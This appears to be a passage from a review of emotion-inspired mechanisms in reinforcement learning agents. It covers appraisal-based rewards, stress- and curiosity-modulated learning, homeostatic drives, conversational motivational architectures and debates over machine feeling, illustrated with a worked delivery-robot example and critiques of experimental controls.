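An emotion that changes nothing inside the agent may still be useful to somebody watching it or to somebody whose emotions it predicts. Zhang, Broekens and Jokinen (2023), in *Modeling Cognitive-Affective Processes with Appraisal and Reinforcement Learning*, built a model that predicts how a person would feel about an event. It computes four of Scherer's appraisal checks from the signals of a Q-learning agent:

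| Check | How the model computes it | The robot at the closed charger |
|---|---|---|
| Suddenness | how rarely this event has followed the same action before | closed on 2 of 10 visits, so 0.8 |
| Goal relevance | size of the prediction error times the learning rate | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Conduciveness | the same product with its sign, rescaled so that 0.5 is neutral | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| Power | average value of the available actions minus the lowest | driving on is worth 2 and waiting −4, so −1 − (−4) = 3 |

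A classifier then turns the four numbers into emotions. A sudden, relevant setback produces rage if the agent has a lot of power and despair if it has almost none. An agent has zero power if all its available actions are equally bad.

Zhang and colleagues compared the model with people who read short stories about technology, such as one in which the internet fails during an online exam. In the first experiment, 42 people rated how strongly the character would feel each of seven emotions, and the model accounted for 65% of the variation in their average ratings. When 30 other people had to choose one emotion for each story, the figure rose to 92%. In a third experiment, which used only anxiety, despair, irritation and rage, the model accounted for 29% of the variation in ratings and 62% of the variation in choices.

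The 92% is less impressive than it looks because Zhang and colleagues wrote each story to fit the appraisals of one emotion, then wrote a small decision problem for the agent to match the story. The result shows that people label such stories much as Scherer's theory does, but not that an agent in an unfamiliar situation would reach the right appraisals. Four checks are also too few to separate all the emotions, since fear and despair have identical profiles in the model.

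Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, address a problem that arises when people teach robots. Observers often take a robot that is exploring or failing for one that is not learning, and a teacher who believes this may interrupt at the wrong moment. Hilpert and colleagues propose a signal called Insight, which is the average size of the last *N* prediction errors:

$$\text{Insight}_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\delta_{t-i}|$$

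They tested it on a simulated cleaning robot that earned 0.5 for each patch of dirt, earned 1 for reaching the exit and lost 1 for breaking a vase. With *N* set to 5, Insight peaked during the first 2,400 steps, before the robot's rewards visibly improved. It later faded nearly everywhere except around the vases, because the robot had learned to avoid them and so never got used to breaking one.

Insight ignores the sign of the error, so a teacher could not use it to tell joy from distress. A more serious problem is that large errors don't always mean the agent is learning. A delivery robot that always delivers at once and already has accurate values has nothing left to learn, but it still gets errors of +12 on four deliveries in five and −48 on the fifth. The average size of its errors stays at 19.2. The cleaning task would hardly show this problem, because each object always earned the same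 reward. Hilpert and colleagues have yet to test whether teachers understand the signal or teach better with it.

### Appraisals as extra reward

Pedro Sequeira, Francisco Melo and Ana Paiva let appraisals affect behaviour by turning them into intrinsic reward. In the notation of the survey by Moerland and colleagues, the agent's total reward is

$$r_t=\tilde r_t+\sum_{j}\phi_j\,\zeta_j(g_t)$$

Here *r̃*ₜ is the reward from the task, and each ζ is an appraisal that the agent computes from its history, *g*ₜ. The weight φ determines how much that appraisal counts.

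Sequeira and colleagues used four appraisals. Novelty is high in places the agent has seldom visited, and control is high in places it has visited often. Valence compares the current reward with the value of the state. Motivational relevance is 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the estimated number of steps to the goal, so it rises as the agent gets closer. The agent is rewarded for both novelty and control, so their relative weights determine whether it explores or stays in familiar places.

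If the delivery robot gives relevance a weight of 2, it receives a reward of 0.4 when it is four steps from a charger and 1 when it is one step away. It therefore learns to approach the charger before it has ever recharged. But a robot that stays one step from the charger receives 1 at every time step, and after eleven time steps it has received more than the 10 it would get for a delivery. The weights have to be right, so Sequeira and colleagues searched for those that led to the best performance on the task itself.

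According to the survey, agents with such rewards earned more on average than ordinary agents in tasks where they had to find resources and sometimes avoid enemies. But the survey also notes that the comparison is flawed, because only the emotional agents could estimate their distance to the goal. The same flaw affects an experiment by Marinier and Laird, in which agents with emotional rewards learned a maze faster. An agent that can tell whether it is getting closer to the goal should learn faster, whether or not that information is called an emotion.

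In later work, Sequeira and colleagues used genetic programming to search for useful reward signals instead of choosing the appraisals by hand, and interpreted the signals as appraisals only afterwards. Genetic programming generates many formulas, keeps those that work best and recombines them. This is better evidence for appraisal theory than adding novelty by hand, because the formulas were selected only for performance, whether or not they resembled emotions. The interpretation is the weak point, because many formulas that count visits will look like novelty or control to someone who already has those appraisals in mind.

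Williams and colleagues did something similar with a robot that had to navigate. They trained two internal signals to adjust its settings and named them afterwards. Progress and control activated the first signal, which made the robot drive faster, so they called it "happy". Pain and novelty activated the second, which made it drive slower, so they called it "fear".

### When to explore and when to reconsider

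An agent that always takes the action with the highest value may never discover a better one. Many agents therefore choose at random but favour good actions, with probabilities

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

The higher β is, the more often the agent chooses the action it values most. If a delivery robot values delivering at −2 and recharging at 6, it recharges 69% of the time when β is 0.1 and 98% of the time when β is 0.5.

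In experiments from 2007, Broekens and colleagues used an agent's valence to set β. Valence depended on how the agent's recent rewards compared with its long-term average reward. In another version, valence controlled how far the agent simulated the results of its actions. According to the survey, this kind of control improved exploration.

Designers can't tell from psychology whether a good mood should make a robot stick to what is working or try something new. In *Q-Learning with Basic Emotions*, Badoy and Teknomo (2016) chose the second option, so their agent moves at random when joyful and otherwise takes the best action it knows. Other designers have made agents switch to a different behaviour when frustrated, which is closer to the first option.

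Sandra Gadanho and John Hallam gave emotions to a small wheeled robot that had to find food in an enclosure by choosing when to avoid obstacles, seek light or follow a wall. The robot derived happiness, sadness, fear and anger from signals such as pain after a collision and restlessness when it made no progress. The strongest emotion served as its reward. The learning program also used emotions to detect when an event required a new decision, much like Simon's interrupt mechanism.

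They compared this controller with three others: one that reconsidered at regular intervals, one written by hand and one that acted at random. According to Badoy and Teknomo's summary, the emotional trigger drastically reduced how often the robot had to run its learning program. The comparison with regular intervals is useful because it isolates timing, but it doesn't show whether a plain alarm for collisions and lack of progress, without emotions in between, would have worked just as well.

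Gadanho's later design, ALEC, paired an emotional learner with a cognitive one. The emotional learner formed rough associations that covered almost any situation the robot met, but it sometimes generalised too far. The cognitive learner was more accurate but covered only the few cases that seemed most important. The robot's reward was the change in its overall well-being, a single number that depended on needs such as energy. This replaced the separate emotions, such as fear and anger, that Gadanho had previously used as the reward.

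### Stress, curiosity and confidence

Tiwari (2025), in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, used three emotional signals to adjust how an agent learns. Stress builds up when events turn out worse than expected, and raises the learning rate. Curiosity measures how badly the agent predicts its surroundings, and adjusts how random its actions are. When the agent's value estimates are steady, confidence is high and the agent changes its policy more cautiously.

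For stress, σ, the rules are

$$\sigma_t=0.95\,\sigma_{t-1}+0.05\max(0,-\delta_t),\qquad \alpha_t=\alpha_{\text{base}}\,(1+5\tanh\sigma_t)$$

When the calm delivery robot finds its charger closed, the error of −4 raises its stress from 0 to 0.2, and its learning rate almost doubles. A pleasant surprise adds no stress. The learning rate can't exceed six times its base value, however high the stress.

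Tiwari tested the agent on a cart that has to keep a pole upright. After 500 attempts, the simulator more than tripled gravity and doubled the mass of the pole. The emotional agent regained 90% of its performance within 50 attempts, whereas an agent trained with the standard algorithm PPO never recovered. Their success rates were 76.5% and 18.6%. When Tiwari switched off the link between stress and the learning rate, the emotional agent failed too.

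The last result shows that the higher learning rate mattered, but that rate need not come from stress. By the time gravity changed, a fixed schedule had cut the ordinary agent's learning rate to 0.00001, so it could hardly learn anything new. Stress raised the other agent's rate to 0.0018, which is 180 times as high. If the formula is right, the agent without the stress link kept the base rate of 0.0003, so a moderate constant rate was probably not enough. The test did not include an ordinary agent with a constant rate of 0.0018, or one that raises its rate whenever its score collapses. Such an agent might have done just as well, because the emotional agent's stress stayed at about 4 even after the agent recovered. That kept its learning rate almost at the maximum, so for the rest of the test it behaved much like an agent with a high constant rate.

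The evidence for curiosity is weaker. In a maze with a single reward, Tiwari's agent succeeded 88.7% of the time, against 12.4% for PPO and 55.2% for PPO with a standard bonus for novelty. Tiwari attributes this to curiosity, but reports no test with curiosity switched off. Tiwari also writes that the agent acts less randomly once it knows an area, but the formula makes it act more randomly there.

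### Emotion or any tuned signal?

Badoy and Teknomo's experiment shows that an emotional agent can gain an advantage that has nothing to do with emotion. Their agents searched for a goal in a 15-by-15 grid. The emotional agent took about 99,000 steps in total to find the shortest path, and the ordinary agent about 110,000, a statistically significant difference. But the emotional agent could move two cells at once when joyful or angry, while the ordinary agent always moved one. The emotional agent could therefore cover the 12 cells to the goal in as few as six moves.

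The ordinary agents also made random moves at a fixed rate, which was 90% in some runs. The emotional agent's rate fell from about 30% to 10% as it learned. Programmers commonly build such a decline into ordinary agents, and a fair comparison would have included an ordinary agent with one. Even with these advantages, the emotional agent did not take significantly fewer steps per attempt. Ordinary agents that made random moves less than half the time took fewer steps than it did.

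The earlier literature has similar problems. Moerland and colleagues found that no researcher had repeated another's test, and that many papers left out details needed to rebuild the agent. Most researchers who measured learning compared their agent with an unemotional one, but that comparison can't separate the value of an emotion from the value of extra information or better parameter settings. To do so, an experimenter would have to give the unemotional agent the same information and tune it as thoroughly. A further control could feed the emotional agent its own stress signal from an earlier run. If the agent recovered just as well, the signal would not need to reflect what was happening to the agent at the time.

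None of the experiments described here passes all these tests. Their results support the more modest claim that a signal tracking novelty, setbacks or progress can help an agent learn. Researchers with no interest in emotion reached the same conclusion through work on topics such as intrinsic motivation and reward shaping. Emotion theories may still be a useful source of ideas for signals, and Sequeira's genetic programming is a promising way to test those ideas without assuming they are correct.

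A sceptic who doubts that agents need emotions to choose actions can point to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo learned to estimate its chance of winning and searched through possible moves, and it chose extremely well without being given emotions. Li and colleagues report a related complaint, that emotional modules make systems more complex without improving their main task. They cite a robot assembly task in which people found an expressive, apologetic robot more personable than a neutral one, but the expressive robot took significantly longer. That robot only displayed emotions, so it is not evidence about emotions that guide choice, and AlphaGo is the stronger case for the sceptic.

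A defender of Broekens's theory would concede the sceptic's point by replying that AlphaGo did have something like joy and distress, since its estimates rose and fell during a game. If emotions arise that way, a designer need not add any. A better reply is that Go has one goal, fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can simulate its moves exactly, whereas a delivery robot has several conflicting goals and surroundings that change without warning. The survey quotes Lola Cañamero's advice to put no more emotion in an agent than the complexity of its situation requires, and by that standard Go requires very little.

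If this reply is right, emotional signals should help more as a task gets harder, even against a well-tuned ordinary agent. Researchers could test this by adding goals and sudden changes to the task one at a time. A designer should still be cautious about the result, because Li and colleagues also describe humanoid iCub robots with battery sensors that moved more carefully as their power ran down, although nobody had programmed them to be anxious. A fear signal for the delivery robot would have to improve on the caution it could learn from reward alone.

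## How can an agent choose actions by its felt needs?

Most of the learning agents described so far receive a reward that a designer set in advance. For an animal, however, the value of a meal depends on the state of its body, since food is good for it when it is hungry and bad for it when it has eaten too much. In 2011, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed that a reinforcement learning agent could likewise derive its reward from its own internal state. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) sets out this theory under the name homeostatically regulated reinforcement learning.

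### Reward as a fall in drive

The agent has several internal quantities, such as energy or temperature, and a set point for each. Its drive is the distance between its internal state and those set points, and its reward is the amount by which an event reduces the drive:

$$d(H)=\Big(\sum_i|h_i^*-h_i|^m\Big)^{1/n},\qquad r=d(H_t)-d(H_{t+1})$$

Here *hᵢ* is the current level of one quantity, *hᵢ\** is its set point, and *H* stands for all the levels together. The numbers *m* and *n* shape the function. When both are 2, the drive is the straight-line distance between the current levels and their set points.

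Suppose the delivery robot has set points of 80 for energy and 100 for integrity (freedom from damage). A worn wheel has reduced its integrity to 90.

| Event | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges from 20 to 80 | 60.8 | 10 | 50.8 |
| Charges from 70 to 80 | 14.1 | 10 | 4.1 |
| Charges from 80 to 90 | 10 | 14.1 | −4.1 |
| Charges from 70 to 80 with integrity at 50 | 51 | 50 | 1 |

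Charging gives a robot much less reward when its battery is nearly full. The battery takes in less energy then, and each unit of energy is also worth less. Ten units of charge give a reward of 9.8 when the battery is at 20, but only 4.1 when it is at 70. Charging past the set point reduces the robot's reward. Charging is also less valuable when the robot is seriously damaged, because the battery is then only a small part of what is wrong with it.

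The robot also avoids risk. At an energy level of 60, a guaranteed ten units are worth 8.2, while an even chance of twenty units or nothing is worth 6.2. Yoshida and colleagues list risk aversion and the effects of a low battery and other needs as properties of functions in which *m* > *n* > 1. In this example both are 2, and the robot avoids risk and values charge more when its battery is low only because its wheel is worn. If its integrity were perfect, ten units would be worth 10 at any energy level up to 70, and the robot would be indifferent to risk.

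The robot would lose reward overall if it let its battery run down for the pleasure of charging it. Running down from 80 to 20 loses it 50.8 in reward, and charging again returns 50.8 later, when discounting has made it worth less. Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted deviations from the set points. The proof requires discounting because, without it, the rewards along any path add up to the first drive minus the last, so a slow recovery would score as well as a fast one.

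Because the agent maximises reward over time, it can also act before a need arises. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, a bell rang before an animal was exposed to cold. The animal learned to shiver at the bell, which made it slightly too warm at first but kept it closer to its proper temperature overall.

This theory explains where reward comes from better than it explains why a robot would do the job it was built for. A delivery robot that needed only a charged battery and working wheels would learn to stay beside the charger, because making deliveries satisfies neither need. Its owner would have to give it another need that deliveries do satisfy.

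### Coupling one agent's needs to another's

The need an agent acts on could be another agent's. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested this with two simulated agents, in a setup based on experiments where monkeys shared food through a mesh. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and high energy had a 10% chance of dropping at each step. Only one agent, the possessor, could reach food, and at each step it either ate or passed food to its partner. The episode ended if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps in a row.

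The possessor's drive was about 3 when its own energy was low and close to 0 when it was high. In one condition it cared only about its own energy. In a second it could also observe its partner's energy. In a third it could not observe the partner's energy, but half of the partner's drive was added to its own:

$$D=D_{\text{possessor}}+0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

In the fourth condition it had both the observation and the coupling.

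The possessor learned to share food only when its drive included its partner's. Observing the partner's state was not enough on its own. With the shared drive alone, the possessor passed food often and indiscriminately. When it could also observe the partner's state, it passed food more often when the partner was low on energy. The results were similar when the possessor had to carry food across a grid, and when two agents moved freely and an accident occasionally left one unable to move until the other fed it.

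Knowing its partner's need did not by itself lead the possessor to help. That is more informative than the expected result that an agent rewarded for its partner's welfare helps. In the terms used earlier, the observation gave the possessor cognitive content without valence. By the same reasoning, a delivery robot would have a motive to deliver a parcel if its drive were coupled to the customer's need for it, but not if it merely detected the customer's impatience.

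In those experiments, the simulator supplied the partner's true energy level. Yoshida and Man then had the possessor infer it from an outward expression, a set of five numbers that both agents generated from their energy in the same way. The possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expressions, then applied what it had learned to its partner's. On the grid, the pair survived for about 350 steps with observation alone, about 2,150 with coupling alone, and between 2,600 and 2,800 with both. The method relies on the two agents expressing need in the same way, so a robot that learned from the sound of its own motor could not use that knowledge to read a customer's frown.

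### From PSI to a conversational agent

The psychologist Dietrich Dörner's PSI theory also starts from needs but adds modulators, which change how an agent thinks and acts without changing its goals. Joschka Bach developed the theory into MicroPsi, an agent architecture with modulators such as arousal and the threshold for switching goals. Ben Goertzel and colleagues adapted these ideas in OpenPsi, which they used mainly for agents with physical or virtual bodies.

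Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, redesign OpenPsi for agents whose actions are mostly things they say. Their agent's needs include competence, reducing uncertainty, affiliation, affinity with the user, legitimacy, nurturing and aesthetic coherence. It tries to keep each need within an acceptable range, so it does not go on comforting a user who is already calm. The pressure from a need is its urge:

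$$u_i=\omega_i\,\varphi_i(t_i-n_i)$$

Here *tᵢ* is the target, *nᵢ* is the current level, *ωᵢ* is the need's importance, and *φᵢ* is a curve that can make the urge rise sharply once the gap is large. Six modulators then summarise the needs and urges.

| Modulator | What it changes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | how positive or negative the agent's thinking is | the balance of pleasure and pain signals |
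| Arousal | speed of thought and action | the sum of all urges |
| Dominance | approach or avoidance | expected reward and present competence |
| Resolution level | attention to detail, at the cost of speed | overall urge minus urgency |
| Focus | how firmly the agent keeps to its current goal | the strength of that goal, and urgency |
| Exteroception | attention to the user or to its own thoughts | whether the pressing needs can be met outside or inside |

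The modulators are set before the agent appraises the situation, so they affect how it appraises the user's message. The agent may treat the same complaint as a threat when aroused and as a question when calm. In EMA, by contrast, the agent appraises an event first, and the emotion follows from that appraisal.

Next, the agent lists possible actions, such as empathising, asking for clarification, searching the literature or staying silent, and scores each one:

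$$\text{Score}(a)=\sum_i w_i\Big(\prod_j C_{ij}(a)\Big)^{1/p_i}\prod_k\big(1-D_{ik}(a)\big)$$

For each goal *i*, the *C* terms are considerations in favour of the action, *pᵢ* is their number, the *D* terms are objections, and *wᵢ* is the goal's weight. Suppose a delivery company's chatbot considers promising a customer that a parcel will arrive today. For the goal of competence, the promise scores 0.9 for answering the question and 0.1 for being likely to come true. The rule multiplies these scores and takes the square root, which gives 0.3. An ordinary average would give 0.5 because it lets the high score make up for more of the low one.

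An objection of 1 reduces its own goal's term to zero, but the other goals' terms still count. If the promise scores 0.9 for nurturing, an objection of 1 under legitimacy leaves that 0.9 unchanged. The formula therefore does not guarantee that objections act almost as vetoes, as Mikeda and Goertzel write that they do, especially on grounds of legitimacy or safety. A designer who wants a true veto would have to enter the objection under every goal or apply it to the total.

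Finally, the agent blends these careful preferences with those of a faster process that responds to the most pressing need. The fast process gets more weight when urgency and arousal are high, and less when the situation is ambiguous or risky. An outer rule from the MetaMo framework limits how much the agent's motivational state can change in one step.

### A feeling before acting, an emotion afterwards

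Mikeda and Goertzel distinguish feelings from emotions by when they occur. A feeling is a readout of the agent's needs and modulators before it acts, given as a mixture of labels such as concern and curiosity. An emotion comes after the action and labels the outcome by whether the action succeeded, who was responsible, and how the agent's needs changed compared with what it expected.

In one example, a distressed student starts a session with a meditation guide. The guide's needs for nurturing, affinity and competence become pressing, its arousal rises, and the readout is "concern". The fast process favours empathising, while the careful one favours empathising and then guiding the student's breathing. The guide chooses the careful process's option. When the student responds well, the outcome receives a label close to relief, and the guide becomes more likely to do the same in similar situations.

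The emotion therefore influences later choices through learning, much as Baumeister and colleagues suggested for people. The role of the feeling is less clear, because Mikeda and Goertzel say that it prepares the agent's decision, but no later step in their formulas takes it as an input. Appraisal, the list of actions and the scoring rule use the needs and modulators directly, so the guide would make the same choice if a programmer deleted the label "concern". The label would help an engineer inspect the agent, but the needs and modulators would motivate its actions.

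Mikeda and Goertzel have not tested the architecture in experiments, and they describe the work as a synthesis that is neither fully implemented nor validated. They worked through their two examples by hand. In the second, a research assistant asks a clarifying question before it searches. It is not yet known whether the six modulators would improve a conversational agent's choices.

### Confidence as a feeling

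*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026), by the neuropsychologist Mark Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, describes a simulated agent with three needs and feelings that are meant to do more than label its state. The agent senses its body and surroundings only through limited signals, so it has to infer how urgent each need is.

The agent uses active inference, a theory in which an agent acts so that its observations match the ones it prefers. A policy here means a possible sequence of actions. The agent gives each policy π a number *G*(π), its expected free energy, which in the usual form is the sum of two parts. Risk measures how far the expected observations differ from the preferred ones, and ambiguity measures how little they would reveal about the agent's true state. Low numbers are better, and the agent chooses with probabilities

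$$P(\pi)\propto e^{-\gamma G(\pi)}$$

Here γ is the agent's confidence in its policies, not a discount factor. It works like β in the exploring agents described earlier, so the more confident the agent is, the more often it takes the option it rates best.

Solms and colleagues have the agent prioritise one need at a time, taking into account its other needs and the opportunities around it. They compare this with a lecturer who notices a full bladder only when the lecture ends, unless the need becomes acute. The agent picks a policy for the prioritised need, and its confidence in the policy rises or falls as it compares what happens with what it expected. It changes course if necessary. It handles its other needs with routine policies, in which its confidence stays fixed. Solms and colleagues equate the agent's affect with its changing confidence that it is succeeding in staying alive.

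They argue that such a signal is most useful when routines fail. For example, automatic breathing is no longer enough when an animal is trapped in a burning building. If the animal can register whether each attempt is easing or worsening its suffocation, it can change its mind before it is too late. The signal also has an object, in the sense used throughout, because the rise or fall in confidence concerns a particular need.

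### Experiments on prioritising needs

Members of the group tested part of this idea in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026). They put an agent in a six-by-six grid with food and water. It had to manage hunger, thirst and suffocation, which set in when it stood in water, and it also had a meaningless fourth internal signal. One version of the agent read each signal correctly 65% of the time. Another read the signal for its most urgent need correctly 90% of the time and the other three about 57% of the time, so both versions had the same total accuracy.

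The second version survived all 60 steps in 41% of trials, compared with 20% for the first. A third version, which sharpened the signal for its least urgent need, did worse than the first. This is a better control than most experiments on emotional agents use, because the second and third versions had equally uneven signals and differed only in which need got the more accurate one. The ability to switch mattered more when hunger and thirst took turns as the most urgent need than in easy layouts, where an agent that always attended to hunger did just as well.

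*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) then compared sharper signals with stronger preferences. An agent with stronger preferences finds water more attractive as it gets thirstier, much as in homeostatic reinforcement learning. Any of the three needs could now kill the agent if left unmet, and drinking used up oxygen.

| Agent | Share of a 120-step episode survived |
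|---|---|
| Even signals, fixed preferences | 0.56 |
| Stronger preferences for urgent needs | 0.67 |
| Sharper signal for the most urgent need | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.94 |

The gain from preferences alone was uncertain in the 11 layouts behind these figures. In 72 further layouts, preferences and sharper signals each helped on average, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The comparison somewhat favours sharper signals, because the agent could sharpen its oxygen signal but had no oxygen supply to prefer. Even so, the results suggest that an agent gains both from knowing its most urgent need accurately and from caring more about it.

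These experiments support prioritising needs, but they do not test the signal that Solms and colleagues call affect, because Grimbly and colleagues kept γ, the agent's confidence in its policies, fixed in every version. Testing the theory's central claim would mean comparing an agent whose γ changes with success and failure to one whose γ is fixed at the best constant value.

### Would such an agent feel anything?

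In an informal vote at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, researchers on animal and artificial consciousness chose hedonic place preference as the most compelling single test for consciousness in a non-human agent. Zebrafish, for example, return to a place where they received a drug such as cocaine, even though it meets no nutritional need. A natural explanation is that they like how the drug feels.

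Solms and colleagues describe how to run this test on their agent, but they report no results. The experimenter would present signals that used to accompany the satisfaction of a need, without satisfying it. They predict that the agent would wrongly infer that relief is near, prioritise that need and keep returning to the signals until the need grows strong enough to outweigh them.

They accept that passing would prove little by itself, since a critic could say that someone had merely hijacked the agent's reward signal. They reply that human addiction fits the same description, so the answer depends on the mechanism. In their view, a feeling has three features. It is good or bad for the creature that has it. It has a distinct quality, because hunger and suffocation are different kinds of need that cannot simply be added up. It also stands out from needs the creature is not attending to. Their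 agent is meant to have states with all three features. It has access to its body only through its own inferences, which may be wrong, and they think this gives it a point of view. They conclude that such an agent may plausibly feel something.

The strongest objection is that this argument uses "subjective" to mean both relative to the agent and felt by the agent. A low battery is bad for the robot and not for the charger, but it does not follow that the robot feels anything. The same applies to the agent's uncertainty. Solms and colleagues argue that a zombie, a creature that behaves but feels nothing, would notice that the drug had no food value and stay away. But that zombie has better information than their agent. A zombie with the same unreliable signals would make the same mistake and keep returning.

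Solms and colleagues can answer that nothing is left to explain once an agent has the three features, because feeling consists of having them. This is consistent, but it assumes functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. According to SciTechDaily's *We May Never Know if AI Is Conscious, Says Cambridge Philosopher*, Tom McClelland holds that there is no evidence either that the right computational structure produces consciousness or that consciousness has to be biological. On that view, even a perfect description of the agent's mechanism would not show whether it feels anything.

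Behaviour is even weaker evidence of consciousness, because an engineer can build in the signs. *ReCoN-Ipsundrum* (Sanyal, 2026) compared agents with and without affect-coupled control. After a painful stimulus, the agent with affect stayed cautious 18 times as long as the one without. Sanyal argues from such results that behavioural signs of consciousness should be backed by evidence about the mechanism that produces them.

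The dispute over whether the agent feels makes no difference to what it does. Programmers on either side would predict the same choices from the same code. The dispute does matter for how people should treat the agent, and a designer may prefer to avoid the question.

### Emotion-like control without consciousness

In *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*, Borotschnig (2026) asks whether a designer can use emotions to control an agent's actions without including the features that prominent theories connect with consciousness. Borotschnig is concerned with access consciousness, in which information is available throughout a system for flexible use, and takes no position on whether the system has subjective experience.

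The architecture draws on two sources of affect: the agent's present needs, which produce drives, valence and arousal, and a memory of past situations, each stored with the affect and success that went with it. Suppose the delivery robot is far from a charger and its battery is low. Its present needs favour seeking power. Its memory retrieves similar situations and returns a general unease and a leaning towards whatever worked before, but no details of the earlier trips. The robot combines its needs with this remembered affect, favours a broad policy such as "seek" or "avoid", and then works out which way to drive. High arousal makes its choice more decisive. Afterwards it evaluates the result and stores the episode.

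Four restrictions are meant to keep access consciousness out:

| Restriction | What the delivery robot may not have |
|---|---|
| No global broadcast | a shared workspace that its planning, memory and language systems can all use freely |
| No representation of its own states | a record in its controller that it is afraid, as opposed to a fear signal |
| No autobiography | a running summary of its own history |
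| Bounded learning | training that adjusts several of its systems together |

Borotschnig gives a simple controller that satisfies all four restrictions to prove that one can exist, but did not test whether it chooses better than a controller without affect. The robot could even have a mood, in the form of a running average of its recent affect, as long as it did not store the average as part of a life story. The fourth restriction rules out training a whole system end to end, which is how engineers build many of the most capable learning agents. Training can also create a hidden shared workspace inside a network, so inspecting the design would not be enough to rule one out.

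Solms and Borotschnig disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they mean different things by consciousness. Solms and colleagues think that feeling came before thought and does not depend on it. If they are right, removing the workspace and the autobiography would leave feeling intact. A version of Borotschnig's controller that inferred and prioritised its needs under uncertainty might then still feel them. If feeling requires an agent to represent its own states, as some higher-order theorists hold, the second restriction would rule out feeling.

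## How can emotions decide which goal or task comes next?

A need such as hunger sets an agent's goal for as long as the need lasts. But a delivery robot with a full battery and working wheels still has to decide whether to carry parcels, explore a new street or answer customers' questions. The physicist Claudius Gros calls this the time allocation problem, in which an agent has to choose what to do next and how much time to give each activity. He proposes that the agent rate its activities by the emotions they bring and aim for a particular mix of those emotions.

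### Why an agent cannot plan its whole life

*Emotions as Abstract Evaluation Criteria in Biological and Artificial Intelligences* (Gros, 2021) gives two reasons why an agent could not maximise utility over its entire future, however much computing power it had. Most complex systems are chaotic, so forecasting them further ahead takes exponentially more computing time. The agent also has to predict other agents, who are trying to predict it. If they all get more computing power, each becomes harder to predict and none gains an advantage.

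This rules out an exact calculation but not a good approximation. AlphaGo could not search every possible game of Go either, and it still beat Lee Sedol. A better argument, from *A generic framework for task selection driven by synthetic emotions* (Gros, 2019), is that different activities may have no common score to approximate. A program that plays Go and chess online could compare the two games by how often it wins. If its owner then connects it to a chat room where people ask about chess positions, it can't use win rate to compare chatting with playing, because a chat has no winner.

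The goal can also change within one activity. In *Emotional control*, Gros (2011) points out that a chess player normally tries to win, but may try to lose to their own child without making it obvious. Gros proposes that emotions determine which utility function a person tries to maximise at a given moment.

*Self in NARS, an AGI System* starts from a similar argument. NARS is a reasoning program that has to handle many tasks with limited time and resources, and no designer could specify the best way to divide these in every situation. NARS therefore compares the actual state of each event with the desired state and records how close they are as a satisfaction value between 0 and 1. A running total of recent values measures how well it is doing overall. This gives NARS a single scale for all tasks, whereas Gros wants several.

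### Matching experience to a character

Gros's scheme grew out of an earlier idea about the brain's control systems. In *Emotions, diffusive emotional control and the motivational problem for autonomous cognitive systems*, Gros (2009) suggested that a control process is emotional if it has a preferred level of activity. For example, a process that responds to sensory signals would be "bored" after a long time without them and "stressed" if they never stopped. The agent would learn to avoid both situations. Gros acknowledged that there was no direct clinical evidence for this.

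In the later scheme, called time allocation via emotional stationarity (TAES), the agent rates each activity after finishing it. It might rate a game as satisfying if it won, as challenging if its chance of winning fell very low at some point, and as boring if that chance stayed above 70%. A program like AlphaGo can get these chances from the estimates it made during the game. Over many games, the agent records how often each activity has been satisfying, challenging or boring.

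The designer gives the agent a character, which is a set of target frequencies for these experiences. If the agent spends a share *q* of its time on each activity α, its overall experience is

$$E_i=\sum_{\alpha}q_{\alpha}\,p_i^{\alpha}$$

where *pᵢ* is how often activity α produces experience *i*. The agent adjusts the shares to minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its character and its experience. This is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise:

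$$D=\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{E_i}$$

Here *Pᵢ* is the target for experience *i*. Suppose an agent's character sets targets of 0.5 for satisfaction, 0.3 for challenge and 0.2 for boredom. These experiences have occurred with frequencies of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 in its games of Go, and 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 in its games of chess.

| Share of games that are Go | Satisfying | Challenging | Boring | Divergence from character |
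|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.097 |
| 75% | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.024 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.157 |

The agent should play each game half the time. It could do this by tossing a coin before every game, but a run of heads would leave it out of balance for a while. Gros therefore adds an emotional drive, which is the gap between each target and the agent's recent experience:

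$$M_i=P_i-p_i(N)$$

where *pᵢ(N)* is how often the agent had experience *i* in its last *N* activities. If the agent has just played ten typical games of chess and *N* is 10, only 0.1 of its recent games were challenging. Challenge is 0.2 short of its target, and satisfaction and boredom are each 0.1 over. The agent now has a reason to play Go, and five games of it would on average bring all three back to their targets.

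An agent that maximised satisfaction would play only chess. Gros's agent turns away from chess when it has been satisfied too often, and after several games of Go in a row it has a drive towards boring games. This drive makes some sense, since Gros notes that an easy game may also count as relaxing. A suitable fixed reward might produce the same mix of games.

Gros contrasts TAES with designs in which a programmer specifies which events make the agent angry and what it does when angry. In TAES, emotions affect behaviour only indirectly, by evaluating what the agent has done. These evaluations need not feel like anything or resemble human emotions, though a resemblance would make the agent easier to understand.

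If an agent also has to earn something, Gros suggests giving more weight to earnings from activities that fit its character. In the example, a credit won at Go would count for more than one won at chess, because Go on its own has the smaller divergence. Alternatively, the designer could treat earning as a fourth kind of experience with its own target.

### What Gros's scheme leaves open

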